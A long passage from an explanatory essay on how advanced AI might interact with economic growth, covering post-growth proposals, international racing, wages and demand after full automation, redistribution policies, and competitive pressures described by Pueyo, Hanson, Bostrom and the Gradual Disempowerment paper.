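They would replace GDP with the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need in areas such as health, education and work, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the climate, fresh water and other natural systems can take. The aim is to keep every indicator between the two rings without maximising any of them, an approach called satisficing. Humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people lack essentials. In a hypothetical example, AI improves health, education and access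 to energy but worsens employment, equality, climate change and water use. GDP could rise throughout without reflecting these losses.

To stay inside the outer ring, O'Neill and colleagues propose limits on energy and materials, which could include "compute budgets" for AI or limits on the energy that data centres use. They estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubled about every 23 months between 2016 and 2024. At that pace, data centres using a constant amount of energy could do 39 times as much computing after ten years. A steady state in Daly's sense could therefore coexist with an intelligence explosion, and only a limit on computing itself would directly slow AI.

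They also propose a job guarantee, which would use the gains from AI to fund work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and the restoration of nature. They prefer this to a universal basic income alone because they fear that income without work would leave people without a purpose. To support this, they compared job satisfaction in 417 occupations with estimates of how easily machines could do each job. The jobs rated easiest to automate in 2013 were the less satisfying ones, but that pattern weakens or even reverses in estimates from 2023, because language models can do parts of the work of teachers and therapists. After full automation, though, machines could do the guaranteed jobs more cheaply too. The case for the guarantee would then depend on how much the work benefited the people doing it and those who preferred a human helper.

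Finally, they want common ownership. AI companies could become non-profits with a social purpose, or governments could develop AI together in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would favour AI that works as a tool over AI agents that make decisions for people. They also suggest that advanced AI could help a society plan production around needs instead of prices, with citizens voting on the options. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for tools, because a system that drew up the options for a whole economy would greatly influence the result.

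O'Neill and colleagues do not model any of this. They point to two existing models, EUROGREEN and COMPASS, which include environmental and social effects and which researchers could adapt to study AI. They argue for their central claim, that the risks would be much lower in a post-growth economy, without estimating the difference. Testing it would require an account of how quickly such an economy would develop AI, how much it would spend on safety, and what its rivals would do, since countries would still be racing each other even if one of them ended the race between its own companies.

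### The case for more growth

The strongest objection to stopping growth is that most people are still poor by the standards of rich countries. Dividing today's output more equally would help but could not make everyone comfortable. *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (Naudé, 2023) cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that raising everyone to the income of the 88th percentile of Americans would add $674 trillion a year to the world economy.

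Daly answered that rich countries should slow down to free resources and ecological space for poor ones, and share technical improvements with them at no charge. This would let poor countries grow, but not enough to give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American, which Binder estimates would take a more than tenfold rise in output. A society with advanced AI could instead grow first and stop later. Explosive growth could produce such a rise in about a decade, and Daly's definition allows a temporary move to a higher level. But if today's economy already exceeds most planetary boundaries, a tenfold expansion would have to be extraordinarily clean.

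Growth also makes it easier to help some people without hurting others. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 20% of its income. If the economy grows by 20% in a year and all the extra income goes to that half, its income doubles and nobody else loses anything. In an economy of constant size, doubling the poorer half's income would take a quarter of the richer half's. Naudé argues that when the total is fixed, redistribution replaces production as the basis of the economy and groups turn against each other.

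He thinks the West has already experienced some of this. Growth there has slowed since the 1970s, the share of entrepreneurs among working Americans fell from 7.8% in 1985 to 3.9% in 2014, and trust in the American government fell from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019. In his view, pursuing more degrowth would be mistaking "the brake for the accelerator". Slow growth did coincide with these declines, but the correlation doesn't show which were its effects and which were its causes. Western countries also still depended on growth to fund pensions, repay debts and provide jobs, so their experience is a poor test of institutions designed to do without it.

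The effect of zero growth on innovation is easier to quantify. In Jones's research equation, technology still improves when research effort is constant, but ever more slowly. With λ at 1 and β at 3, in line with the estimate for the whole American economy, technology that now improves by 2% a year would take about 117 years to double instead of 35. This loss is serious, but a steady-state economy could move machines from making goods into research, and better computers would raise research effort without using more energy. The loss would be largest for countries that stopped growing before machines could do research.

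A last argument for growth is that it pays for cleaner technology. If repairing past damage costs a fixed $5 trillion a year, that is 5% of a $100 trillion economy but only 0.5% of one ten times as large. If pollution grows along with output, however, the cost of repair grows too and the share stays at 5%. Daly thought that rich countries had already reached "uneconomic growth", where further growth does more harm than good. Even Naudé accepts that the world has not separated growth from material use. He doesn't expect green growth to prevent ecological damage in time, but still thinks that less growth would make matters worse.

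### Susskind and Parrique

The economist Daniel Susskind argues for growth in *Growth: A Reckoning*, and the degrowth economist Timothée Parrique answers him point by point in *A response to Daniel Susskind* (2025). Degrowth goes further than a steady state because rich countries would first shrink their economies. Parrique describes it as a democratic and fair reduction in production and consumption that protects wellbeing.

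Their main disagreement is about technology. Susskind argues that ideas have no limit, and that the last fifty years are a poor guide to the next fifty thousand. He says that taxes, starting with a carbon tax, could steer invention towards clean technology, as could subsidies, laws and social norms. Parrique replies that this confuses what may be possible one day with what countries can do before their deadlines. He compares it to telling a patient with lung cancer to keep smoking because some smokers stay healthy. He writes that no country has ever reduced its total ecological footprint while its economy grew, and that cheaper solar panels do nothing for biodiversity or plastic pollution.

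Advanced AI would strengthen both positions. If machines did a century of research in a decade, technologies that Susskind places in the far future could arrive in time. Parrique's example of an aviation industry that cannot go carbon-free by 2030 assumes human engineers and slow replacement of aircraft. But the same machines could also expand production much faster than efficiency improved.

Susskind also says that degrowth is simply a recession, whatever its intentions. Parrique concedes that the economy would shrink but compares this to a diet, and he proposes shorter working hours and guaranteed jobs to prevent unemployment. He adds that human needs can be satisfied, since people need enough medicine, teachers and floor space rather than 2% more every year forever. This is more convincing for floor space than for medicine, because people who have enough treatment for the diseases doctors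 can treat today still want cures for the others.

Susskind and Parrique disagree less about politics than they seem to. Susskind thinks degrowth is impossible in practice, and Parrique admits that he can think of few places where a politician could win an election on it. But Parrique replies that societies have done "impossible" things before. French taxes and benefits reduce the gap in living standards from 18:1 to 3:1, and governments introduced lockdowns within weeks during the Covid pandemic. Lockdowns were temporary, though, and a steady state would have to survive many elections.

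Parrique's final argument is about the burden of proof. If degrowth turns out to be a mistake, countries can start growing again, whereas mistakenly continuing to grow could destroy the biosphere. This is a persuasive reason for caution about irreversible damage, but stopping growth can also do irreversible harm. People die while they wait for cures, and a country that resumes growth after twenty years may be far behind one that never stopped.

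### One country stops, another does not

Suppose two countries begin with equal economies. One grows by 20% a year, while the other grows by 2% or stays the same size.

| Years | Fast country's output compared with one growing at 2% | Compared with one of constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 5.1 times | 6.2 times |
| 20 | 26 times | 38 times |
| 30 | 131 times | 237 times |

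The gap soon affects security. If the country growing at 2% spends a tenth of its output on its armed forces and the faster-growing country spends a fiftieth, the faster-growing country has the larger military budget after ten years. After twenty years, its budget is five times as large. Nuclear weapons might protect the slower-growing country for a time, but a rival with 26 times its output could afford to look for a defence against them. Mill's warning about the independence of poorer countries applies much more strongly when the gap opens in two decades.

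An agreement among most countries would not solve this. If countries with 99% of world output grow at 2% a year and the rest grow at 20%, the faster group overtakes the others combined in 28 years. If it starts with 10% of world output, it takes less than 14. Limits on energy and heat would not stop the faster group in time, since energy use growing at 20% a year takes 47 years to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

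Daly saw a milder form of the problem, in which a country that makes its firms pay for environmental damage loses business to countries that do not. He proposed tariffs to make up the difference. Tariffs work when the other country needs to sell its goods abroad, but an economy whose machines can make nearly everything at home would have much less to lose from them. Daly also planned to share knowledge freely, which would give the growing country whatever the steady-state country invented.

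Coordination would therefore need a quantity that every country could check. GDP would be a bad choice, because each government calculates its own and services can grow without harm. Energy use, mining and the number of advanced chips are better candidates. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in under four years. The new power stations, mines and data centres would be hard to hide from satellites, though improvements in software would be much harder to see. Industry in space would need the same rules.

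Detection helps only if someone can respond. The steady countries could keep the ability to grow and announce that they will use it if others break the agreement. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 2% a year while the other secretly grows at 20%. If the slower country notices after three years and matches its rival's rate, the rival stays about 1.6 times larger. If it takes ten years, the rival stays about five times larger. A quick response therefore removes much of the advantage of cheating, as it does in arms control. But the reserve of factories and robots this requires might alarm other countries.

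Poor countries would also be unlikely to accept a freeze at today's incomes, so any workable agreement would have to let them catch up or give them a large share of the permits and their revenue. Joint development of AI, as O'Neill and colleagues propose, could reduce the fear that a rival will develop it first. Neither such an agreement nor joint development looks close in 2026. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, including calls from some leaders of AI companies, because China might gain an advantage.

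### What people say they want

Many Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but that does not mean they want a smaller economy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 8% said it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Fortune reports that most people in the same poll thought it highly important both to limit environmental harm and to make the American economy grow.

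Answers about growth depend heavily on the question. When pollsters make people choose between environmental protection and economic growth, most usually choose protection. In Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*, from March 2026, 58% put environmental protection ahead of growth. Researchers at the University of Vermont found the same percentage across 92 countries, but warn against reading it as support for post-growth economics. In the *Global Green Attitudes Survey 2025*, from the Green Economy Coalition, which campaigns for greener economies, 84% chose stronger protection even if it slowed growth.

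Trellis' *Growth at any cost is losing its luster* reports that 48% of people surveyed in 15 countries, when given the option, wanted equal priority for growth and the environment, three times as many as in 2017. Part of that rise may come from a change of method. The 2017 survey used telephone and face-to-face interviews, while the recent one was online, according to GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026).

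AlphaGalileo's *Most Europeans see economic growth as essential for a sustainable future* reports a survey of 17,000 people in 13 countries, in which 60% considered growth essential for goals such as public services, life satisfaction and environmental protection, and fewer than 10% were clearly sceptical. Yet Resilience lists a 2022 study in which 61% of people in 34 European countries favoured post-growth, so the two majorities are unlikely to both reflect firm opinions.

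*Views of EU citizens on economic growth and implications for climate policy* finds that nearly 60% of citizens but only 14% of academics hold pro-growth views. The Conversation's *Idea of green growth losing traction among climate policy researchers* describes widespread doubt about green growth in rich countries among nearly 800 specialists. The citizens' assemblies that post-growth writers recommend might therefore reach conclusions those writers would dislike.

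Some evidence suggests that abundance would make people more willing to stop pursuing growth. Post-growth views are more common in richer and more equal countries, and the 2022 study found less support for them among disadvantaged people. Roll Call's *Most Americans Choose Environmental Protection Over Growth* (2014) suggests that Americans favour the environment more when they think the economy is healthy. A steady state might therefore be easier to choose once the gains from machines had reached everyone. However, these surveys compare countries and years with fairly ordinary incomes, and respondents were not asked whether they would stop if a rival kept going. One person in the AP-NORC poll, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the argument for racing China that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

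## Who buys the output if wages collapse

Most people live on wages, so if full automation made wages collapse, they might not have the money to buy the goods it made plentiful. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in nearly every model in which machines can do all the work. Wages would not necessarily fall with it, because a small share of an enormous output can still be good pay.

### Wages after full automation

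Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ even slightly, the two groups can specialise. The existing workers' total pay then rises, although people in the occupations where the newcomers are best may lose. When technology improves only the machines, the formula is

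wage = constant × output^(1/σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold, even though labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%. If σ is 5, wages rise 2.5-fold. With perfect substitution, wages stay the same unless technology also makes people more productive.

Robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools that people work with. Investors shift money between robots that work alone and tools for workers until both earn the same return. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if tools earn a third of the income in jobs that people do, making robots four times as productive halves wages. Workers' productivity would have to grow at least half as fast as the robots' to keep wages from falling.

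Scarce land pushes wages down further, because each extra machine has less land and fewer resources to work with. If land and resources always earn a share m of income, and technology again improves only the machines, wages rise with output only if σ is below 1/m. At today's share of about 5%, that limit is 20, so wages could rise even if machines replaced workers very easily. With perfect substitution, a hundredfold rise in output would lower wages by about 22%. If the share were 20%, the same rise would lower them by 68%.

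Wages may also rise for years before they fall, as Korinek and Suh found in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which Trammell and Korinek summarise. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, and each worker becomes more valuable. But if automation advances faster than firms can build machines, there are eventually too few machines for all the tasks they could do. People then compete with machines on those tasks and earn only what a machine would earn for the same work.

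The table gives a simple example of this path. The machines can do three times as much work as the human workforce, their number stays constant, and σ between tasks is 0.5.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 70% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages more than double and then return to where they started, while output never falls. New kinds of work would not prevent the fall in wages, since machines with every human ability could do the new tasks too. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust. They are less sure that wages would settle so low, because the same historical data fit formulas that give quite different final wages.

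### How sales could fall while capacity grows

The writers Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier warned that automation could destroy its own market, because workers are also customers. Imas tests this idea with a model in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and introduces it with a parable from Tom Cunningham. On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, they move to the coconut groves and total output rises. When a machine takes over the coconuts as well, the workers have no other work and no income. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 and the workers can't buy the rest.

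Growth models usually assume that there are buyers for whatever an economy can produce. In Imas's model, firms produce only what they can sell:

output = C₀ + c × output, so output = C₀ / (1 − c)

C₀ is spending that does not depend on current income, such as purchases from past savings. The other term, c, is the average share of income that people spend, weighted by workers' and owners' shares of total income.

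Suppose workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend 40%. With a labour share of 60%, c is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73, and a C₀ of 27 gives an output of 100. If automation cuts the labour share to 5%, c falls to about 0.43 and output falls to about 47.

The fall happens in rounds. Moving 55 units of income from workers to owners first reduces spending by 55 × (0.95 − 0.40), or about 30. Firms cut production by that amount, which lowers people's incomes by 30 and their spending by another 13. The next round removes between 5 and 6 more, and the total fall eventually reaches 53.

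Cheaper goods work in the opposite direction by raising C₀. The table shows output for different labour shares.

| Labour share after automation | C₀ unchanged | C₀ up by half | C₀ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 40% | 71 | 107 | 142 |
| 20% | 55 | 83 | 110 |
| 5% | 47 | 71 | 94 |

If C₀ rose by more than about 120%, output would grow even with a labour share of zero. A collapse therefore depends on preferences. Owners must spend a much smaller share of their income than workers do, satiation must keep C₀ from rising much as prices fall, and new products must not lead owners to spend more. In Imas's example, workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 20%. A 30% fall in prices raises C₀ by only about 5%, and output drops by 48%.

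Imas uses the history of lighting to illustrate satiation, but the evidence is ambiguous. The real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and Imas argues that people did not use 40,000 times as much. One reader of the essay put the increase at about 13,000-fold per person. On those figures, spending per person on light fell by two thirds, but people found uses for far more light than most would have predicted in 1800.

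The example also assumes that total wages fall by 96%, from 60 to about 2.4. The labour share could also fall to 5% if wages stayed at 60 and output rose to 1,200, and workers could then buy as much as before. None of Trammell and Korinek's cases with plausible numbers has wages falling by close to 96%. Sales would collapse only if there were mass unemployment, or if wages fell far below the level that competition with machines alone would produce at first.

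### Why firms might automate anyway

In the two-group example, owners' income rises only from 40 to 45, because they have lost most of their customers. But a single firm that replaces its staff saves all of their wages and loses only a tiny part of its own sales, since its workers spend most of their money elsewhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that this incentive can lead firms to automate so much that both profits and workers' incomes fall.

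It also finds that basic income and a tax on capital income leave the incentive unchanged. Retraining and shares for workers weaken it, and only a tax on automation removes it. But the tax rate would be hard to get right. Slowing automation would also sacrifice some of its benefits, so the tax makes sense only if the lost sales are a serious problem. If governments can maintain spending in other ways, they have much less reason to discourage firms from using better machines.

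### Whether savings become machines

The calculation so far leaves out investment, where money that owners do not spend would normally go. Suppose firms in the economy producing 100 invest 15, and C₀ is 12. After the labour share falls to 5%, keeping output at 100 would take investment of about 45. If firms instead keep investing 15% of what they sell, output drops to 28, because weak sales reduce investment and lower investment reduces sales further. With Imas's figures, keeping output at 100 would take investment of more than half of output, and output falls to 37 if firms keep investing the same share of sales.

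When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates usually fall until the two match. The collapse Imas describes therefore requires something to stop rates from falling far enough, such as the difficulty of pushing them much below zero while people can hold cash. Imas argues that cheaper loans would not help by then because firms would lack customers, not credit.

Investing 45% of output could be normal after full automation. In models where machines build machines, investment of about that share produces growth of 40% a year, so the savings that cause a slump in one model fund explosive growth in the other. If a new machine earns 50% a year, owners have a strong reason to order more, and interest rates would rise rather than fall. The return depends on somebody eventually wanting the output, but a few owners who always want more wealth could keep investment going for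 a long time, as could firms that buy only from one another.

Falling prices also help, but mainly people who still have some money. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* proposes that central banks allow "good deflation", in which prices fall because production has become cheaper. They would aim for steady growth in total nominal spending and let prices adjust. If spending stayed constant while output grew by 30% a year, prices would fall by 23% a year, and a fixed wage or pension would buy 30% more each year.

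Someone with no wage, pension or savings would gain nothing from falling prices. Rapid deflation also makes the floor on interest rates a bigger problem. If prices fall by 23% a year, cash gains 30% a year in purchasing power, so investors will build machines only if they expect to earn more than 30% on them. This would do no harm while machines earned 50%, but it could cause a slump once scarce land or satiated demand had reduced their return. A central bank could avoid that by letting total spending grow fast enough to keep prices steady.

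Imas thinks GDP is unlikely to fall. A fall would require the labour share to drop very far before owners found anything new to buy or governments reacted. Imas thinks weak demand is more likely to keep growth near the low end of forecasts than to reverse it. This seems right for full automation, when machines earn very high returns. The risk looks greater in a transition in which office workers lose their incomes quickly and machines cannot yet build more machines.

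### When too little saving is the problem

Seth Benzell and colleagues describe a much slower route to lower output in "Robots Are Us", which Imas summarises. Each person in the model works when young and lives on savings when old. Some workers write code that helps produce goods, called "corn". Others provide personal services, called "prayers", that machines cannot supply. The savings of the young pay for the economy's capital.

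Suppose code starts to last longer. Programmers are in great demand at first because their work stays useful, so wages, saving and output all rise. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. Once a chess program can beat every human player, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers move into personal services, which lowers wages there too. Young people with lower wages save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with, and its wages fall again.

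In one simulation where the young save little, national income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below where it began. Wages end up 25% lower and the capital stock 65% lower, although there is more useful code than ever. When the young save much more, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

In Imas's model, owners cause the slump by spending too little. In Benzell's, firms have enough customers but too little capital, because the old owners spend what the young would have saved. The same owners cannot do both at once. Capital owners today save more than wage earners, which counts against Benzell's version. Each period in Benzell's model also lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds time to respond. A shortage of customers calls for directing income to people who will spend it, while a shortage of capital calls for directing it to people who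 will save it.

### Transfers, shares and public funds

In the two-group example, each dollar that a tax moves from an owner to a worker immediately raises spending by 55 cents. To keep output at 100 with a labour share of 5% and C₀ unchanged, the government would have to move 55% of all income. If cheaper goods had raised C₀ by half, 30% would be enough, and if they had doubled it, about 6%. Preventing poverty takes a smaller share still if output has grown a lot, because 10% of an economy ten times today's size equals today's GDP.

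Economists disagree about the best way to do this. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess eleven policies by how much agency they give people, how well they protect welfare, whether they would work across different scenarios, and how feasible they are. Their essay appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the institute's essays express their authors' views, not Google's.

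A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies and recommends a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. Under this tax, the government pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a reduction of 50 cents per dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $15,000 from the government. This suits a period when many people still have some work, and it costs less than paying everyone. The paper's ranking relies on an automated evaluation by several agents, so it is closer to organised opinion than to evidence of the policies' effects.

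Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask which incomes would still be worth taxing. In their model, production needs physical capital and instructions from people or AI. After full automation, AI software is plentiful because it can run on any suitable hardware, while chips and robots are scarce. Physical capital's share of income therefore rises towards 100%, and the shares of people and AI software fall towards zero. A "token tax" on the use of AI models could help for a while, but would eventually have almost nothing left to tax.

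Growiec and colleagues also point out that equal payments do not by themselves reduce the gaps between incomes, so it matters who pays for them. If nearly all income comes from capital, taxing it at 50% and sharing out the revenue equally would halve those gaps. Capital ownership is now very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of listed shares over 0.9. The researchers study only inequality, using a model with no shortage of customers, and discuss effects on growth only in passing.

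The effect of a capital tax on growth depends on which part of the return it takes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will fund a project, from rents, which are anything they earn above that. Taxing rents does not discourage investment, but taxing the normal return does. If investors need 10% and a machine earns 50%, a tax of half the income still leaves them 25%. If the machine earns only 12%, the same tax leaves them 6%, so they don't build it.

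| Method | Effect on spending | Effect on investment | As the economy grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments from a tax on capital income | Raises it, since recipients spend more of their income than owners do | Reduces it where the tax cuts into the normal return | Payments fall behind unless the law ties them to capital income |
| Shares for everyone ("universal basic capital") | Raises it once the shares pay dividends | Depends on how the state gets the shares | Dividends grow with the capital stock |
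| Public investment fund | Depends on how much it pays out | Can be positive, because the fund reinvests the rest | The fund grows with the capital stock |
| Equal payments from a consumption tax | Raises it less, since workers pay much of the tax | Little effect if the rate stays constant | Revenue falls short if AI systems capture the income |

The last column matters a lot when growth is explosive. A basic income that starts at 20% of GDP and keeps the same purchasing power would fall to 1.5% of GDP after ten years of 30% annual growth. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their own incomes.

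Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that would pay dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's already does. It could address both kinds of slump, since it would give people money to spend and keep the rest invested. Imas argues that it would also avoid the disincentives of a tax on AI companies, but this depends on how the fund gets its shares. If the state buys them at the market price, investors lose nothing, though the state must raise the money. If companies must hand over 20% of their shares for free, their investors keep 80% of future profits, just as they would under a 20% profits tax.

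Paying out more now would also leave the fund with less to pay out later. Suppose it earns 50% a year. If it pays out 10% of its value each year, it grows by 40% a year, and if it pays out 40%, it grows by only 10%. At the lower payout rate, it pays a quarter as much in the first year, but its annual payments overtake those at the higher rate within six years and are almost three times as large after ten. People without wages cannot wait six years, so if the fund started small, they would also need ordinary transfers.

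Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans support making AI companies share stock with a sovereign fund, although the White House's $27 billion equity strategy has no rule on this. If only one country required it, companies might move abroad. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss would limit such moves by basing each company's contribution on its domestic sales.

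Payments and shares also differ in how much power they give people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe the worry that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because elites needed workers, who could strike. People living on a basic income would have no such leverage over a government that decided to stop paying. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. But retired people now live among workers whose labour the economy still needs, so their pensions are weak evidence of what would happen after full automation.

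Shareholders would keep their dividends and votes even if a company moved abroad. Imas would forbid people to sell these shares, as would Growiec and colleagues, because those who sold would end up with neither wages nor capital. Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, to replace the strike. They recognise that this would be dangerous if done badly, and offer it mainly to show how much more control citizens could have than a monthly payment would give them.

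## Competition that rewards growth without human benefit

Dividends, taxes and public funds can support people after full automation only if firms and governments keep paying. Each of these payments is a cost to a firm trying to outgrow its rivals. Several writers argue that competition would gradually eliminate these payments. Output could then keep growing while very little of it reached people, even if no AI system had a harmful goal.

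### Firms that keep everything they earn

The ecologist Pueyo explores this in a thought experiment. Superintelligent machines do exactly what markets reward, technology is extremely advanced, and governments exist mainly to support markets. Firms grow by reinvesting their retained earnings, the money left after they have paid everyone else. For all firms together,

retained earnings = F − wL − (i + d)K − g

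F is output, wL is the wage bill, and K is capital. For each unit of capital, households receive i in dividends and interest, and d wears out. Net taxes are g. Payments between firms cancel out. If the firms that retain most grow fastest, their share of the economy rises, and wages, dividends, interest and net taxes each move towards their minimum.

Pueyo suggests that people might stay cheaper than machines for jobs that need little strength or thought, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines need scarce metals. These workers would earn only enough to stay alive and keep working. Machines would replace others, including senior managers. Wages could fall to zero if machines did all the work, but Pueyo doesn't take this for granted.

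Dividends could disappear because a firm that pays nothing to households has more to reinvest. Such a firm might be a non-profit or belong to other firms. Pueyo adds that owners are losing their role in deciding where capital goes, since automated systems were already making half to two thirds of American share trades by 2015. Taxes would shrink to whatever firms agreed to pay for services such as policing.

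The table illustrates the process with made-up numbers. Firms own capital worth 300 and produce 100 a year, of which 10 replaces worn-out equipment. Households and governments spend all they receive, and replacing workers does not change output or the amount of capital.

| Stage | Wages | Dividends and interest | Taxes | Left to reinvest | Growth of capital | Output that firms buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
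| Start | 60 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 3.3% | 20% |
| Machines replace workers | 0 | 12 | 8 | 70 | 23% | 80% |
| Payments to owners stop | 0 | 0 | 8 | 82 | 27% | 92% |
| Taxes stop too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 30% | 100% |

In the last row, people buy nothing. Steelworks sell to robot makers, which sell to mines, which sell to steelworks. Firms never run short of customers because they buy from one another, and GDP grows explosively. Pueyo points out that this demand would serve no purpose, and is unsure whether total growth would be as fast as possible if each firm maximised its own growth.

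The weakest step in the argument is the one from paying dividends to paying none. Few investors would fund a firm that was never going to pay them, and shareholders can replace managers who refuse to pay dividends. A dividend also slows growth only if the shareholder consumes it. Someone who spends it on newly issued shares finances as much growth as a firm that keeps the money. Competition therefore puts pressure on owners to consume less, but this doesn't end their ownership, and the heavy savers who might come to own most of the economy would still be people.

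Pueyo replies that people living on the profits of firms far more capable than themselves would be like parasites, which usually die young and persist only by breeding fast. Unlike parasites, though, shareholders have a legal claim to what they live on, so the dispute is about whether the law would keep enforcing that claim.

### Minds that can be copied

Similar pressure could act on workers. Hanson has spent decades studying an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one, but an em's owner could copy it with all its skills for the price of the hardware.

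Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is neutral about having copies of herself. She agrees to a copy if its wages would pay for its hardware and leave it a life worth living. Lenders will fund the hardware if they expect the copy to repay them. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their pay, and she keeps agreeing until pay reaches the lowest level she would accept. Other lawyers can't protect their wages by refusing to make copies, because a few willing lawyers are enough to drive pay down. A large share of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of one person.

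Hanson explained to Gizmodo where pay would settle:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost / number of trained copies) + a margin that keeps two ems competing

Suppose the hardware for an em costs $2,000 a year to rent and run, and training it for the job costs the equivalent of $50,000 a year. A single trained em would have to earn $52,000 a year. If 10,000 copies share the training cost, each needs to earn only $2,005 plus the margin, which is too little for a human lawyer to live on. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems of a thousand different people compete for jobs. The economy would double every few weeks, largely because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

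Hanson's 2001 model, in which growth rises to 45% a year, illustrates the gap between total and individual income. Over ten years, output rises 90-fold and the number of human and machine workers rises about 2,900-fold, so output per worker falls to about 1/32 of its initial level. Hardware prices fall equally fast, so each machine can still pay for itself.

Even at subsistence, ems need not feel hunger or sickness, and Hanson expects them to spend their free time in beautiful virtual places. But they might work twelve hours a day, and most would be temporary copies that end when a short task is finished. Only ems who thought of this ending as more like forgetting a party than like dying would take such work. Lenders would also look for capable people whose unusual values made them willing to work for little, and so able to repay their loans. The population would therefore soon consist mainly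 of minds that accepted these conditions. Selection would still not favour the poorest possible life, because a lineage that copied itself recklessly would earn a lower return than one that invested carefully.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson does not take this selection far enough. If employers can choose a few people out of billions to copy, they should choose humble workaholics with almost no personal life. Ems would then not be ordinary humans, so much of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would be wrong. The criticism seems fair, and it makes the scenario bleaker.

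Hanson is much more optimistic about biological people. They could no longer live on wages, but those who owned land, shares or hardware would get richer about as fast as the economy grew. If people kept only 5% of income while output rose 90-fold, their combined income would be 4.5 times today's world income. Caplan and Hanson agree in another Econlib post that humans could stay well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist. The forecast depends on people saving enough to keep their share and on their property remaining safe.

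Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities. AI has since advanced far faster than brain emulation, so the copied workers are more likely to be AI systems. The argument about wages still applies, since it requires only that workers be cheap to copy. The claim that the workers would be glad to exist is much harder to apply to AI systems, because it relied on the workers being copies of people.

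In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considered how much of a mind would survive competition. Some minds might spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play, while others spend everything on work and on making more copies. Humour and artistic talent may have helped our ancestors by showing others that they were healthy and clever. If minds could prove their abilities using fewer resources, these pursuits would no longer give them an advantage, and minds that dropped them would outcompete the rest. Minds might also replace their own parts with more efficient software until nothing conscious remained. The economy would still be advanced and growing, but nobody would benefit from it.

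Bostrom presented this as a danger, not a forecast. It requires that play and consciousness contribute nothing to good work, and nobody knows whether that is true. Rest and curiosity may be useful even to a mind that competes for every dollar. Hanson expects romance to survive among ems because it is deeply rooted in the human brains they copy, but AI systems might inherit no such traits.

### Institutions that stop needing people

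*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms and workers to whole societies. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also serve people because they cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

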